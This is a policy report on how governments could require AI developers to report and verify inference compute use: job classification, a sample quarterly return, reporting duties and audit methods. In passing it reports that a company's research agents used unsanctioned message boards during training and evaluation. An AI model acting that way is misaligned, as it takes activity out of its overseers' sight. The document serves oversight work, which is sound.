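1. Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the cost of creating open resources that already exist.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
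5. Require itemised reports.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for computation.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Most of these would work in an inference-use report, but the two exclusions need care. A developer that runs someone else's open model should leave out the compute used to create that model but still report every hour spent running it.

The exclusion for risk reduction would seriously weaken an inference-use report. Casper and colleagues include it so that a safety test never pushes a model over a threshold, which is sensible when crossing the threshold brings new obligations. In a record of use, a larger total brings no penalty, and leaving out safety work would omit the hours of the evaluation in which the July incident took place. The EU's training count also excludes that evaluation. Under a rule that copied either exclusion, a company could have run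 tens of thousands of agents without reporting them as training or as inference. Erben and colleagues also point out a practical problem: techniques that make a model safer are often difficult to separate from those that make it more capable.

### Counting each job once

The EU figure and an inference return answer different questions. The EU figure is a total for one model over its whole development, so the same synthetic data could properly count towards two models. A return covers one company's hardware over one quarter, and counting an hour twice would make it add up to more hours than exist. The rule for a return can be quite short. A company puts each job on the first line that fits:

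1. Training, if the job changes any model's weights, or generates or scores material that the company running the job intends to use for that purpose. Generation and scoring go on a separate line from weight updates.
2. External inference, if the job runs a trained model for someone outside the company and its affiliates.
3. Internal inference, if the job runs a trained model for any other reason.
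4. Other or idle, for all remaining hours.

The company classifies each job by its main purpose when the job starts and does not reclassify it later. If a developer serves a chatbot in March and decides in June to train a new model on the conversations, the March hours remain external inference and the June return covers only the new training. On a literal reading, the EU method would require the developer to add the computation for those conversations to the new model's total, because the conversations are private text that a model generated, though the Commission may not have intended that. If a customer buys a developer's outputs to train its own model, the developer reports external inference and the customer reports the training it runs, so neither has to know what the other did.

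This rule also avoids the argument over distillation. Reports list the teacher's training and its text generation in the quarters when each took place, and list the student's training separately. An official who wants a cumulative figure for the student can decide how much of the teacher's compute to include.

The obvious way to abuse the rule is to claim that research agents are generating training data. The claim might even be true, since a developer can train its next model on almost anything an agent writes. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's research model would eventually have supplied training data for other models, so even the July evaluation might have been hard to classify. Reporting generation on a separate line limits the harm, as long as companies also give the model, the tokens and the peak for that line. An official concerned about agents can then add that line to internal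 inference. There is good reason to do so, because OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which means the behaviour in the July incident was not confined to evaluations.

### A sample quarterly return

The following example return is for an invented company. The company has 100,000 accelerators of one type at one site. Over 90 days, this gives 216 million accelerator-hours, and the site's meter records 220 gigawatt-hours. Model A has 100 billion active weights, model B has 30 billion, and model C, which the company has not released, has 300 billion. All three generate text at 10 percent utilisation. The table leaves out input tokens and monthly figures to save space.

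| Use | Model | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Output tokens (trillions) | Peak parallel instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | A | 120 | 216 | 650,000 |
| External inference | B | 30 | 180 | 550,000 |
| Internal inference, AI research | C | 12 | 7.2 | 40,000 |
| Internal inference, evaluation | C | 3 | 1.8 | 30,000 |
| Internal inference, other company work | A | 5 | 9 | 45,000 |
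| Training, generation | C | 12 | 7.2 | 35,000 |
| Training, weight updates | C and experimental models | 18 | – | – |
| Idle | – | 16 | – | – |
| Total | | 216 | | |

External inference comes to 150 million hours, internal inference to 20 million and training to 30 million. A capacity report for the same quarter would list the site and its maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Shares of use differ considerably depending on whether the report counts hours or tokens. Internal use takes 12 percent of the inference hours but produces only 4 percent of the output tokens, because most of it runs on the largest model. An official who received only token counts would underestimate the share of inference hours the company devotes to its own research by nearly two-thirds. Token counts would overstate Model B's share, since it accounts for 45 percent of the external tokens but only a fifth of the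 external hours.

Officials could also calculate the number of operations. Model A's service to customers uses about 4.3 × 10^25 operations over the quarter, more than four times the EU's threshold for training. Generation's share of training depends on the unit used. It takes 40 percent of the training hours but only about 14 percent of the training operations, if weight updates run at 40 percent utilisation.

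If the company reclassified generation from training to internal inference, its reported internal use would rise from 20 million hours to 32 million, though the chips would be doing the same work. Reporting generation on a separate line makes such a move visible. Monthly figures matter just as much, because they show growth within the quarter. The 12 million hours of AI research could be four million each month, or they could rise from 1.7 million in the first month to 3.4 million in the second and 6.9 million in the third. If they rose this way, the company would enter the next quarter using its agents for research at a rate about 70% above the average in the table.

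The company should attach notes explaining how it divided shared chips, which figures it estimated, and why it classified any large borderline job as it did. Casper and colleagues recommend similar notes for training, with a description of each activity, the evidence for any estimate, and the calculation behind the final number.

The rule also has to set a margin of error, and the EU's is too wide to copy. The Commission accepts estimates of training computation that are accurate to within 30 percent, which is reasonable for a threshold that developers may have to assess before a run is complete. In this return, 30 percent of external inference is 45 million hours, more than twice the company's internal use, so a company could hide all its research agents' hours within that margin. Since companies would be reporting hours already used, the margin for accelerator-hours could reasonably be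 a few percent, with a wider one for tokens and peak instances.

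## Who would report, and from which records

The invented company in the sample return owned its chips, built its models and knew who used them. Few real companies are in that position. A request to an AI model often passes through several businesses, each with only some of the information, so a rule has to specify which business fills in each field.

### What each company can see

A data centre owner can meter electricity for the whole site, but if it leases space to tenants, it may not know what chips they have installed.

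A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, the chips' type and location, and how many hours it has billed. If a customer rents whole machines and installs its own software, the provider doesn't see model names or tokens. It sees both when it sells access to ready-made models on its own platform.

A model developer knows which versions of its models it is running, how many tokens they process and how much of that processing is for its own use. It has no such records for copies that other companies run.

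The business that deploys a model in a product, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot, knows best what the model is used for. It can count the tokens it buys but usually can't tell which chips produced them.

| Field | Data centre owner | Cloud provider | Model developer | Deploying business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | No | On its own model platform | For models it runs | Name of the model it buys |
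| Tokens and peak instances | No | On its own model platform | For models it runs | Its own requests |
| Internal or external use | No | Partly, from account names | For models it runs | No |
| Purpose | No | Rarely | For its own use | Yes |
| Accelerator-hours | No | Hours rented, by customer | Hours used, by workload | No |
| Site and chip type | Site only | Yes | Usually | No |
| Energy | Whole site | If it runs the site | Rarely | No |

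### One request, three counts

Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to summarise a claim file, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The insurer buys access through a cloud provider's platform, and a separate developer supplies the model. The insurer receives a usage record with the answer. The cloud provider bills the insurer for the tokens, then sends the developer a statement so the developer can collect its share. If all three companies report what they have on file, the official total will count the same 11,000 tokens three times, as 33,000.

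Accelerator-hours can also be counted twice. When a developer rents 1,000 accelerators for a day, both the developer and the cloud provider can truthfully report the same 24,000 hours.

Collecting reports only from developers would remove the duplicates but leave gaps. If the insurer downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) and runs it on rented machines, the developer has no record of the request and the cloud provider can't see the tokens, so only the insurer can count them.

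The duty to report should therefore fall on the operator, meaning the company that controls the software running the model. The fields would divide as follows:

- The operator reports models, tokens, peak instances, type of use, purpose, sites, chip types and accelerator-hours.
- The cloud provider reports the hours it rented to each large customer, by site and chip type. Officials keep these figures apart and never add them to the operators' hours.
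- The data centre owner reports metered electricity for each site.

A deploying business would report only if it was also an operator. In the insurer's first case, the operator is the cloud provider if its staff run the model, or the developer if the platform only forwards requests. Contracts vary, so the rule should require the two companies to agree in writing which of them reports, and hold the cloud provider responsible if they don't.

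Under this division, a developer could run its research agents through a cloud provider's platform, and the provider would report this as ordinary customer use. To close this loophole, the provider should list use by a model's own developer or the developer's affiliates on a separate line as internal use.

When an agent consults models from two developers, each model's operator should report that model's computation. This is not double counting, because the computations are separate.

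China has a precedent for this kind of rule. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), which sets out China's annual survey of data resources, requires cloud companies to leave out data they store for others. It also requires national laboratories to report the computing capacity they built and the capacity they rent on separate lines, so a statistician can remove any overlap with the owner's figures.

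### Records that companies already keep

The most systematic inventory of usable records comes from Ansari, whose September 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari compared them with the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, then rated each on a four-point scale:

1. Currently deployable: a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use.
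2. Near-term: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up.
3. Requires R&D: important components are missing, and may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the 20, including token accounting, received the top rating. All four vendors already record tokens for each request. They also keep the separate counts that the return requires for reasoning tokens and for input retrieved from storage. Anthropic, for example, gives separate figures for input, output, reasoning, text written to storage and text read from it. An operator could fill in most of the token fields by adding up these records for each model and month.

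Region and account records are also in commercial use, but they fit the return less well. Region records show where a provider accepted and routed a request, which may not be where the accelerators were. In May 2026, the only settings on Anthropic's platform were "us" and "global". Account logs can separate staff from customers, but companies don't necessarily keep them for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so a company that waited until the end of a quarter to count from similar logs would have lost the records for the first two months. Operators should keep running totals and retain them after deleting the logs.

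No vendor in the study offers a figure for energy per request, a mechanism Ansari rates as speculative. Meters do exist for data centres and individual chips. The lack of per-request figures hardly matters for the return proposed here, because the data centre owner can supply one figure for the whole site.

Job schedulers, which are not among Ansari's 20 mechanisms, would be the best source for accelerator-hours. A scheduler is software that assigns jobs to chips, like the layer described in Anthropic's prospectus. It has to track which chips a job occupies and when the job starts and ends, and it handles internal jobs that never produce a bill. It may not record whether a job serves customers, runs an evaluation or generates training data. Staff would have to label each job when they launch it, which is probably the largest piece of new work in the return.

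#### How far the ratings can be trusted

A top rating means that the technology is on sale, which Ansari distinguishes from a complete system that a regulator could rely on. The ratings also assume particular adversaries. A token count that works well for billing customers is weaker evidence when the operator wants to deceive the government.

The evidence is vendors' documentation of services sold to customers, mostly as it stood on 22 May 2026. It gives little indication of whether developers keep equally good records of their own agents. The ratings do not cover smaller hosting companies or people running models on their own computers.

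Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Seven items are too few for either score to be very informative. The finding on token accounting is more reliable than these scores suggest, since anyone with an account can check that the counts exist.

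### What a cloud provider could infer without reading content

An older proposal relies on cloud providers instead. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, written while the 2023 executive order was in force, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, much as banks keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules. They argued that a provider could use information it largely already has to determine whether a customer's workload is training or inference and how much computation the workload has used.

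Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how many hours, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations. Basic technical data on how busy the hardware was can narrow that estimate and help identify the type of work. A large training run tends to keep its chips and network busy at a steady rate for weeks, whereas the load on a service open to the public rises and falls over the day. A provider could observe both patterns without reading any prompts.

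Heim and colleagues judged this likely to be feasible, but they left providers to develop the detection methods and listed evasion as an unsolved problem. Learning finer details, such as whether a customer ran a particular evaluation, would require access to the customer's code and data. The growth of reinforcement learning has since made the classification harder, because a cluster generating answers for training can look from outside much like one serving customers. The method also would not identify the model. It is better suited to the cloud provider's separate list of rented hours than to the operator's return.

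The proposal excluded services that sell access to ready-made models, although Heim and colleagues noted that similar duties could apply to them. These are the services on which a cloud provider can count tokens directly. The proposal included companies that supply their own computing power, so that developers could not avoid the rules by calling their use internal.

### Totals that are already public

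China publishes national token figures. In March 2026, the head of the National Data Administration announced that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Zhu, *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). By June it was above 500 trillion, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV carried in Securities Times (*我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*). The número measures total processing by models, not the number of users or models (TechNode, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026). None of these accounts specifies which companies the figures cover, or whether they include stored input and companies' internal use.

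According to CGTN (2026), ByteDance's Doubao alone passed 120 trillion tokens a day in March. If the government's national figure counted the same things, every other AI service in China would have shared the remaining 20 trillion. It seems more likely that ByteDance and the government counted differently.

The annual total raises a similar doubt. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports that the official survey put use in 2025 at about 21,100 trillion tokens. *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (CnTechPost, 2026) adds that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens during the year. If daily use had grown by the same number of tokens each day, the annual total would have been about 18,400 trillion. If it had grown by the same percentage each day, the total would have been only about 7,900 trillion. Since the published total is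 higher than both, either most of the growth came early in the year, which is hard to reconcile with the "exponential growth" in the headline, or the daily and annual figures come from different counts.

The forms in the survey's 2025 rules have no field for tokens. Companies use them to report their computing capacity and how many times a week their models are used. The token total must therefore have come from an amended form or another source.

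The survey separates inference from training, but by volume of data. Liu gives 101 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) for inference in 2025, out of 199 for the two together, and 2025 was the first year in which inference was ahead. A short video can take up more bytes than a shelf of books, so this ratio is no guide to how the chips divided their time.

China also publishes its computing capacity. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives 2.185 × 10^21 operations per second for AI at the end of June, and a utilisation rate of 71.4 percent for the country's computing facilities. That rate probably measures how much of the equipment was in service or rented out, since it is much too high to be a share of maximum arithmetic speed. Inference's share can't be calculated from the capacity and the June token count either, because it depends on the size of the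 average model. Under the 2N formula, 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 5 percent of the maximum if the average model had 10 billion active weights, and 53 percent if it had 100 billion.

The electricity figures are broader still, because they cover ordinary data services as well as AI. China's internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours in the first part of 2026, over 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to Caijing's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026).

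These figures may improve. In November the National Data Administration said it would develop standards for metering and billing tokens, according to Yicai's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Xinhua's *"小词元"丈量发展大空间* (2026) reports that Guangdong province and the city of Hefei are building platforms that match computing supply with demand and use common rules to trace tokens between companies. A national standard would have to specify who counts each token, since the supply chain described in TMTPost's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026) includes model makers, data-service firms and companies that rent out computing power.

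#### Company announcements and accounts

Companies announce token figures when it suits them. Tencent reported that its Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, but that ratio is of no use to an official who doesn't know the figure for Hunyuan 2. Xinhua also cites weekly rankings from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. Those rankings cover only OpenRouter's own traffic, and the companies that run the models would count the same tokens again.

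Company accounts are more regular and, for listed companies, audited. The cost of serving paying customers normally counts as cost of revenue, and inference for a company's own research counts as research and development. The press figures for Anthropic that Epoch AI relies on are divided roughly this way. The R&D figure therefore combines the cost of running internal agents with the cost of training, without showing either separately.

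Cost is also a poor measure of compute use without knowing the price. At $1.95 per H100-hour, the $2.7 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on inference in 2025 would pay for about 1.4 billion hours, and at $1.50 it would pay for 1.8 billion. Securities filings are still useful, because a company that gives investors and a regulator different figures will have to explain the difference.

### Who should have to file

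A threshold based on use would cover companies that the training thresholds miss, such as a host that serves other developers' models. Accelerator-hours are the best basis for it, because a threshold based on tokens could cover a company that uses little compute and miss one that uses far more. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a threshold of one trillion output tokens a day would cover a company running a model of 3 billion weights on 700 chips, but miss one running a model of 300 billion weights on 60,000 chips.

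The limit might be, for example, 10 million accelerator-hours of inference a quarter, or about 4,600 accelerators running continuously. It should apply to a company and its affiliates together, wherever their chips are.

A company can't know that it has crossed such a limit unless it has been measuring, so the duty to keep records should begin earlier, when it owns or rents enough chips to reach the limit. A company that crosses the limit should file for at least four quarters, which would prevent gaps in the record when its use dips. Developers above the existing training thresholds should file however much inference they run, because a modest amount of internal work by an unreleased model can matter more than heavy use of a public chatbot.

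China's survey selects companies by revenue instead. It includes data-service companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) if they spend a tenth of it on data technology and product development. Revenue is easy to verify, but a well-funded start-up could run a lot of inference before earning any.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. An operator above the threshold would report them like any other model, and officials could use the cloud providers' lists to find large customers that had failed to file. But models on personal computers and small private servers would still go unreported. Xinhua quotes an official who put cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage reports, though, because a downloaded copy may run for years or never run at all.

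Ansari cites research suggesting that many small deployments can together rival a large one, so officials shouldn't assume that the unreported amount is trivial. They could estimate it with a sample survey of smaller hosts and publish the margin of error. The estimate would be good enough for energy statistics, but it would do little to help an official worried about one small group misusing an open model. A reporting threshold low enough to catch that group would be impractical.

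### Privacy, secrecy and burden

Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs. A return of monthly totals avoids most of this problem because it contains no prompts, answers or names of individual users. To prepare it, an operator needs only the counters and can delete the text as soon as its own policies allow. Some risk remains where a line covers very few customers. If only one hospital uses a specialised model, the total for that model is the hospital's own use, so operators should be able to combine such lines.

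Companies have a stronger case on trade secrets. In the sample return, model A produced 216 trillion tokens in 120 million accelerator-hours, or 1.8 million tokens an hour. A competitor who saw this could divide an hourly chip price of $1.95 by that rate to get a cost of about $1.08 per million output tokens. Comparing that cost with the list price would give an estimate of the company's profit margin. The return would also reveal unreleased models.

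For compute figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential returns with published industry totals. This approach would meet both concerns, especially if the totals came out a year late. The delay would not affect officials, who would already have the returns. But a total can reveal a company's figure. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, and if one company dominates, the total is close to that company's figure. An agency should publish a total only when several companies contribute and none accounts for most of it.

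The Chinese survey is one model for confidentiality. Its rules quote the national statistics law, which forbids officials to disclose information that could identify a respondent or to use it for anything but statistics. The second restriction would be too strict for a safety regulator, which must be able to question a company about a sudden rise in internal use. A rule could instead specify which officials may see the returns and what they may use them for. Companies would then have less protection than under a statistical survey, and a collection of returns from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. These risks are a good reason to leave out any field that officials don't expect to use.

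The burden looks manageable for companies of this size. The US Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to take each company about 80 hours a quarter, and an inference return might take about as long once the systems were in place. The Chinese survey's form for data-service companies has 59 numbered items and goes to businesses thousands of times smaller than a leading AI developer. The first year would take more work because companies would have to label jobs and agree on who reports. A rule could reduce that work by accepting estimates for the first two or three returns, provided companies marked them as estimates.

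## How an authority could check the reports

An official who receives a return like the sample one can start by checking that the hours add up. This is compute accounting, which compares reported workloads with the capacity a company is known to have. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain the logic: if declared uses account for nearly all of a company's computing, too little remains for a large undeclared workload. The procedure has five steps:

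1. Establish how many accelerators of each type the company held, and for how long.
2. Multiply by the hours in the reporting period.
3. Subtract the hours of each reported workload, as far as other evidence supports them.
4. Subtract idle time on the same basis.
5. Ask the company to explain the remainder.

The entries in the sample return add up to 216 million hours, the total for the company's accelerators that quarter. This is very weak evidence that the entries are accurate, because the company filled in every line itself and could have calculated any one of them by subtracting the others from the total.

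Suppose officials ask for the invoices behind model A's 216 trillion output tokens and find that customers paid for only 108 trillion. At the reported rate of 1.8 million tokens an hour, those paid tokens account for 60 million hours. Model B accounts for another 30 million, which leaves 60 million of the 150 million hours claimed for external inference unexplained.

At 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, 60 million hours of training would come to about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. That is close to the US threshold of 10^26 and more than eight times the EU's. The company might instead have used the hours to run its own agents, which would bring its internal inference to 80 million hours rather than 20 million. Or it might have served people on a free plan, who receive no invoices. Officials would then ask for those users' account records.

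They could not have found the gap from either kind of report alone. With only a capacity report, they would have known that 216 million hours were available but would have had no reported use to compare with that figure. If the company had filed only a use report, it could have left out the 60 million hours and reported a total of 156 million, and nobody would have known that anything was missing.

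### Four ways a return can be wrong

| Problem | Effect on the return | Where a discrepancy appears |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted chips | It still balances, because the hours are missing from both capacity and use | Suppliers' sales, cloud providers' rental lists or site electricity are too high for the reported chips |
| Wrong labels | It still balances, with one line too large and another too small | Hours on a line have no matching customers, tokens or job records |
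| Changing utilisation | Hours and tokens move apart | Tokens per hour differ from earlier months or from similar operators |
| Honest metering errors | Small gaps or overlaps | Differences recur in the same places, such as failed jobs or chips under repair |

Sales records are the obvious place to start looking for unlisted chips, but public information has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the total. A government could do better by requiring sellers to disclose who their customers are.

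Wrong labels are easiest to detect on the external lines, where a customer can confirm the work. Nobody outside the company can confirm whether a job was AI research, an evaluation or the generation of training data. Chan and colleagues expect developers to track their compute closely because of its cost, and think categorising its uses is the main difficulty.

Utilisation is the weakest point of the method. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and they know of no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside. One of their solutions is to credit the company only with the hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared work. In the sample return, external inference took about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, which comes to the 150 million hours reported at the actual utilisation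 of 10 percent. If officials assumed that a good operator reaches 17 percent, they would credit the company with only about 90 million hours. An honest company would then have the same gap of 60 million hours as one with a hidden training run.

Officials can reduce this problem by basing the assumed utilisation on measurements of similar services and using tokens per hour from the company's own past returns. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping a slow operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

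Another approach is to use sensors to estimate how many operations chips performed, then compare that with the number the declared models needed. This works better for inference than for training, where chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that honestly declares a run of 10^25 operations, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of repeated calculations. A sensor-based estimate would make a third of the work look undeclared.

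Even a small allowance for metering errors could hide a training run. Three percent of 216 million hours is about 6.5 million hours, enough for a run of roughly 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Officials should therefore check whether the errors persist from quarter to quarter, as well as how large they are, because real metering errors should shrink as a company improves its records.

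### Invoices, power bills and sampled records

The least intrusive check is to compare a company's report with records that others hold, such as chip sellers' sales records, cloud providers' rental records, customers' invoices and the electricity supplier's meter readings. If these records agree with the report, officials know that its totals are plausible, but not which model ran or what the company did with chips that it owns and uses itself.

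A power bill is a coarse but useful check on the number of chips. The sample site used 220 gigawatt-hours, or about one kilowatt-hour for each accelerator-hour, including cooling. Another 20,000 unlisted chips running constantly would add some 44 gigawatt-hours, an increase that would be hard to attribute to the weather. The bill would help much less with the 60 million unexplained hours, because chips draw a lot of power in both training and serving. Finer measurements could provide supporting evidence, since Kimpson (2026) distinguished training from serving on a single GPU in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

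*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a version of this check that a US regulator could introduce within about a year. A cloud provider would estimate each large customer's operations from its own records, as Heim and colleagues proposed, and check the sum against the total hours it billed. Where the provider could not measure utilisation, it would use a default figure or infer one from power use. It would report twice a year.

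They rate these audits as relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated company could still evade them. They based both ratings on judgment, not tests. The idea is also new to export control, and as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. But the records already exist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates billing data as currently deployable, though each provider sees only its own customers.

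#### What a sample can establish

The next level is an audit inside the company. An auditor draws jobs at random from the scheduler's log, giving every accelerator-hour the same chance of selection. For each job, the auditor checks the label against the model version, the customer account or internal project, and the chips listed in the log. This also tests the labels on internal work that leaves no invoice.

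An auditor can detect false records by checking a fairly small random sample of jobs. If a share p of the records is false, k random draws will include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example, 60 million of 150 million external hours are in doubt. If the company had invented records for all of them, p would be 0.4, and ten draws would have a 99.4 percent chance of including a false one. If only 1 percent of records were false, the auditor would need about 300 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The total number of records has little effect on the sample size needed, so a large company is not much harder to check than a small one.

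The formula assumes that the log is complete and that the auditor can recognise a false record. Sampling cannot find a job that was never logged, so the auditor also has to count the hours. If jobs were missing from the log, some hours would be unaccounted for.

Checking the reports would mainly take auditors' time and require the company to give up some confidentiality. The methods are familiar from financial audits, but few people are available to apply them. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and recommend that it accredit outside auditors. No such scheme exists yet. Auditors would also need to inspect some hardware in person. A 2026 US indictment alleges that chip smugglers deceived inspectors during such an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that machines work in addition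 to reading their serial numbers.

### Re-running sampled requests

An audit of records still relies on what the company wrote down. A stronger test is to rerun a sample of requests on a computer the auditor trusts and compare the answers. If the company reported that model A produced an answer, model A should produce it again.

Checking the reports is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random, and the company can record the random numbers the software used. The rest comes from rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends partly on how many requests the chip handles together.

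An authority can also allow for the noise statistically. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token from the provider's system with the token a trusted copy of the model would produce. The method detected a model running in a cheaper 4-bit format almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. It adds no work for the provider, and anyone can already use it to check a company that hosts an open model by sending the company test questions.

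The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software on Nvidia chips gives identical results every time, apart from a few routines for compressed models, if the auditor knows five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the company used
- how the company divided the model among chips
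- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the last is a single number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, and it matched several types of Nvidia chip exactly on parts of a small model. The program does not yet cover the designs that most leading models use, in which only some of the weights are active for each token.

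Exact re-running can also give an auditor some evidence on whether the reported hours are reasonable. The rounding often changes with the number of requests processed together, so a re-run can help confirm that number, which strongly affects how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek's for its V4 model, gives the same result regardless of how many requests are processed together, which makes checking easier but removes this evidence.

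#### Cost and privacy

The computation itself takes little time. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active weights, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. One of the accelerators in the sample return could do this in about 11 hours at 10 percent utilisation. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record. Requests from coding agents can be much longer, but even at 100,000 tokens each, re-running 3,200 of them would take one accelerator about a week.

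Privacy is the larger problem, because re-running customers' requests requires their text, and some customers pay for a service that doesn't store it. An authority could draw its sample every week, so that the company can delete the rest soon afterwards, and re-run the sample inside a secured facility that releases only a pass or a fail. An auditor could avoid the problem by sending its own test questions, but these would not show what happened to other people's requests.

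The company also has to let a trusted machine use its secret weights. It may have its own reasons to build such a machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that re-checks outputs for signs that someone is smuggling weights out of the company, without slowing the main service. The same server would also detect ordinary software faults.

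#### Proofs without access to the model

Cryptographers are working on ways to avoid sharing weights at all. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret parts. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes a system that does this for models of up to 13 billion weights and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. That is far too slow to check every request to a commercial service, but it might be fast enough to check a sample.

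The survey also covers a method for checking token counts, in which the provider commits to a fingerprint of each hidden reasoning token so that an auditor can check the number billed. The method detected false counts in up to 94.7 percent of cases. Like the proofs, it needs the provider's cooperation. A customer acting alone can test whether a service matches a model with public weights, but cannot check how many tokens it was billed for.

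Newer work is moving towards large and closed models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) produces proofs for sampled parts of a calculation on models of up to 70 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer confirm that a particular closed model produced a response, including its hidden reasoning, without learning the model's size or design.

These checks can verify only part of a usage report. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that proving a calculation gives a certain result when repeated is no evidence that the original run took place. A match also doesn't establish who sent a request or how many other requests the company processed. Re-running is good evidence for the model field in a return, but officials still need the accounting to check the number of hours.

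### Signed receipts from the hardware

The most intrusive level moves the record-keeping into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data and instructions going in and out. For each piece of work, the second processor issues a receipt recording what data the chip processed and how. It signs the receipt with a secret key, which the case erases if anyone tries to open it.

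If three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to a result, their processors can combine their receipts into one for X + Y + Z operations. They can then issue a simpler receipt for "fewer than L operations", which keeps the exact figure private. Each receipt has to travel with the result to the next device so that no work is counted twice.

For inference, a receipt could confirm which model a company ran and whether required safeguards were in place. A set of receipts could in principle supply most of the computing figures in a quarterly return without relying on the company's own log. But receipts could not show what the computing was for, because, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, the hardware has little information about where inputs come from or who benefits from the outputs. A company would still have to state whether an agent was working for a customer or for its own researchers.

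#### Proving that something did not happen

Receipts can also support a negative claim, such as "we did no other large training run". No single record can prove this, but if a company's receipts cover everything its chips did, including idle periods, and add up to its full capacity, no chip time is left unaccounted for in which the run could have happened.

The sample return shows roughly how complete the receipts must be. At the maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million accelerator-hours. To rule out such a run within the quarter at any level of utilisation, the company would have to account for all but 28 million of its 216 million hours, or 87 percent. To rule out a run at the EU's threshold, it would have to account for almost 99 percent. If the chips can train at twice the speed with 8-bit numbers, the number of hours it can leave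 unaccounted for halves. Officials would also have to add up the unaccounted hours over several quarters, since a run can last longer than one.

The same reasoning applies to inference. A company could support a claim that it had not run an unreleased model by showing that other work used its computing hours. This is harder, because a few agents use so little computing that they could run in almost any hours left unaccounted for.

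#### Readiness

None of this is available yet in the form that Petrie and colleagues describe. They expect early versions to compromise on security, and think physical inspections will still be necessary. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By that estimate, a programme that began now would reach most chips between about 2032 and 2035. It is still unclear how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed through a second processor.

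Some of the technology for checking reports already exists. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they were designed for finding faults, and their readings pass through software that the chip's owner may control. Several chip makers also sell confidential computing, a feature that encrypts data during use and can sign a statement about which program ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could defeat current versions.

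### What suits a domestic regulator, and what needs a treaty

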